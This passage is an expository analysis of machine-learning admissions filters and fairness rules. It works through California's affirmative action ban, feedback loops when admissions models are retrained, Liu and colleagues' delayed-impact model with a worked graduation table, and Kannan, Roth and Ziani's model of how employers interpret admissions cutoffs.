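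The calculation also assumes that only one college changes its filter. California's ban, which removed preferences at seven campuses at once, cost URM applicants an average of about $1,800 a year, more than 50 times the $32 in the table. For every 1,000 URM applicants, it moved 76 out of the three most selective campuses. A student's loss depends heavily on the next-best offer. Ivy-Plus applicants whose likely alternatives were just as good gained almost nothing from getting in, while those who would otherwise have attended an average flagship university became about 4.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1%. If many colleges bought the same flawed filter, students' next-best offers would also be worse, and the loss per person would exceed $7,000 a year.

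### How one year's selections affect the next

A filter can also change the applicants and the data that later filters learn from. According to *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019), computer scientists have studied such effects mostly in theory.

When a model is retrained on each year's admissions decisions, its errors can fade or persist. Suppose fair-minded readers would admit 10% of group A's applicants, but this year's model predicts 8%. If readers settle halfway between their own judgment and the model's, they admit 9%. Next year's model, trained on those decisions, predicts 9%, and readers then admit 9.5%. The error halves every year. If the college drops low-scored files, however, readers never see the applicants the model missed. They admit 8% again, the next model learns 8%, and the college's records contain no sign of the error. The small effect in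 the field experiment suggests that errors would fade at that university, but nobody there has tracked a filter through several rounds of retraining.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether fairness rules help the groups they are supposed to protect once the effects of selection are counted. Its main example is bank loans, and it also discusses college admission. In its model, the prospects of people selected at score *x* change by an average of Δ(*x*), while the prospects of people who are not selected stay the same. The average change for a group is the sum, over all scores, of the share of the group with that score, times the chance of selection at that score, times Δ(*x*).

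Suppose that graduating raises a student's prospects by 10 units, and that leaving with debt and no degree lowers them by 15. Admission then helps, on average, only students with more than a 60% chance of graduating. Group A has 400 applicants, and the college admits those most likely to graduate first.

| Admitted from group A | Chance of graduating, last 100 admitted | Total change for the group |
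|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | +500 |
| 200 | 65% | +625 |
| 300 | 40% | +125 |
| 400 | 40% | −375 |

A college that cares only about its own graduation rate might admit 100 people from group A. If a rule requires it to admit groups A and B at equal rates, it might have to admit 200 people from group A, which helps the group. Admitting 300 would leave the group worse off than admitting 100, and admitting 400 would leave it worse off than admitting none.

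Liu and colleagues prove that rules requiring equal selection rates or equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They also prove that, under a mild assumption, an institution that follows only its own interest never lowers it. If the institution underrates the group's applicants, a fairness rule is less likely to do harm, because the institution would otherwise reject a larger number of able applicants.

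These proofs are about a model. The result for a real college depends on whether Δ(*x*) is negative for the students it would add, as the mismatch hypothesis claims. In California, the applicants with the weakest records lost the most degrees when the preferences ended, so admitting them seems to have been on the rising part of the curve. A college that went much further down its list could still reach the falling part. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes algorithms that estimate a rule's delayed effects from new data and then adjust the rule. An admissions office using earnings for this would wait more than a decade for each adjustment.

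### Applicants' effort and employers' beliefs

Applicants may respond to a filter before it scores them. In economic models dating back to the 1970s, two groups start identical, and each person decides whether to get training that employers can observe only imperfectly. If employers expect little from one group, its members have less reason to train, and the employers' low expectations come true. In a more recent version by Hu and Chen, requiring equal hiring rates in temporary jobs can eventually lead both groups to equal prospects in permanent ones. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) point out in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* that such changes are slow, because a new generation of students has to notice the opportunities and prepare for them.

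After California banned affirmative action at public universities, the University of California received about 250 fewer applications a year from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students. Bleemer estimates that almost 80% of these students would probably have gotten into at least one campus. The drop shows that applicants react to a well-publicized change in their chances. It is much less certain that they would react to a machine-learning filter that few of them know about. The study also measured only applications, not how hard students worked in high school.

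Employers may also draw conclusions about graduates from how their college selects students. In Kannan and colleagues' model, a college admits students by exam score and gives them grades, and an employer then hires those it expects to be worth their cost. Luck affects both exam scores and grades. The employer knows each student's group, each group's typical preparation and the college's rules.

A college that applies the same admission cutoff to everyone can still give employers a reason to treat groups differently. Suppose that preparation averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that exam scores equal preparation plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 2, preparation averages about 1.3 among its group A students and 1.9 among its group B students, because more of the group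 A students passed partly by luck. An employer who knows this will require higher grades from group A graduates, so two equally prepared students can pass the same filter and still have different chances of getting a job.

Kannan and colleagues prove that if a college publishes no grades, setting the same, sufficiently high admissions bar for every group gives equally prepared students equal chances and leaves employers no reason to consider group. If grades carry any information, no sensible admissions rule can make a range of employers ignore group. The only rule that then gives equally prepared students equal chances with all of those employers is to admit nobody.

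The proof assumes that college teaches nothing, that exam scores are unbiased and that employers care only about expected performance, none of which is quite true. Its premise that employers draw conclusions from admission itself is consistent with a study by Brad Hershbein, cited by Dale and Krueger, in which good college grades raised pay less at selective colleges than elsewhere. One would expect this if employers had already learned much of what they wanted to know from the college's name. The study does not show that employers discount graduates from a particular ethnic group. If a filter underrated group A's applicants, those admitted would be stronger than their scores suggested, and an employer would have reason to expect more of them. But the employer would have to know how the college had sorted applications, which colleges rarely publish.
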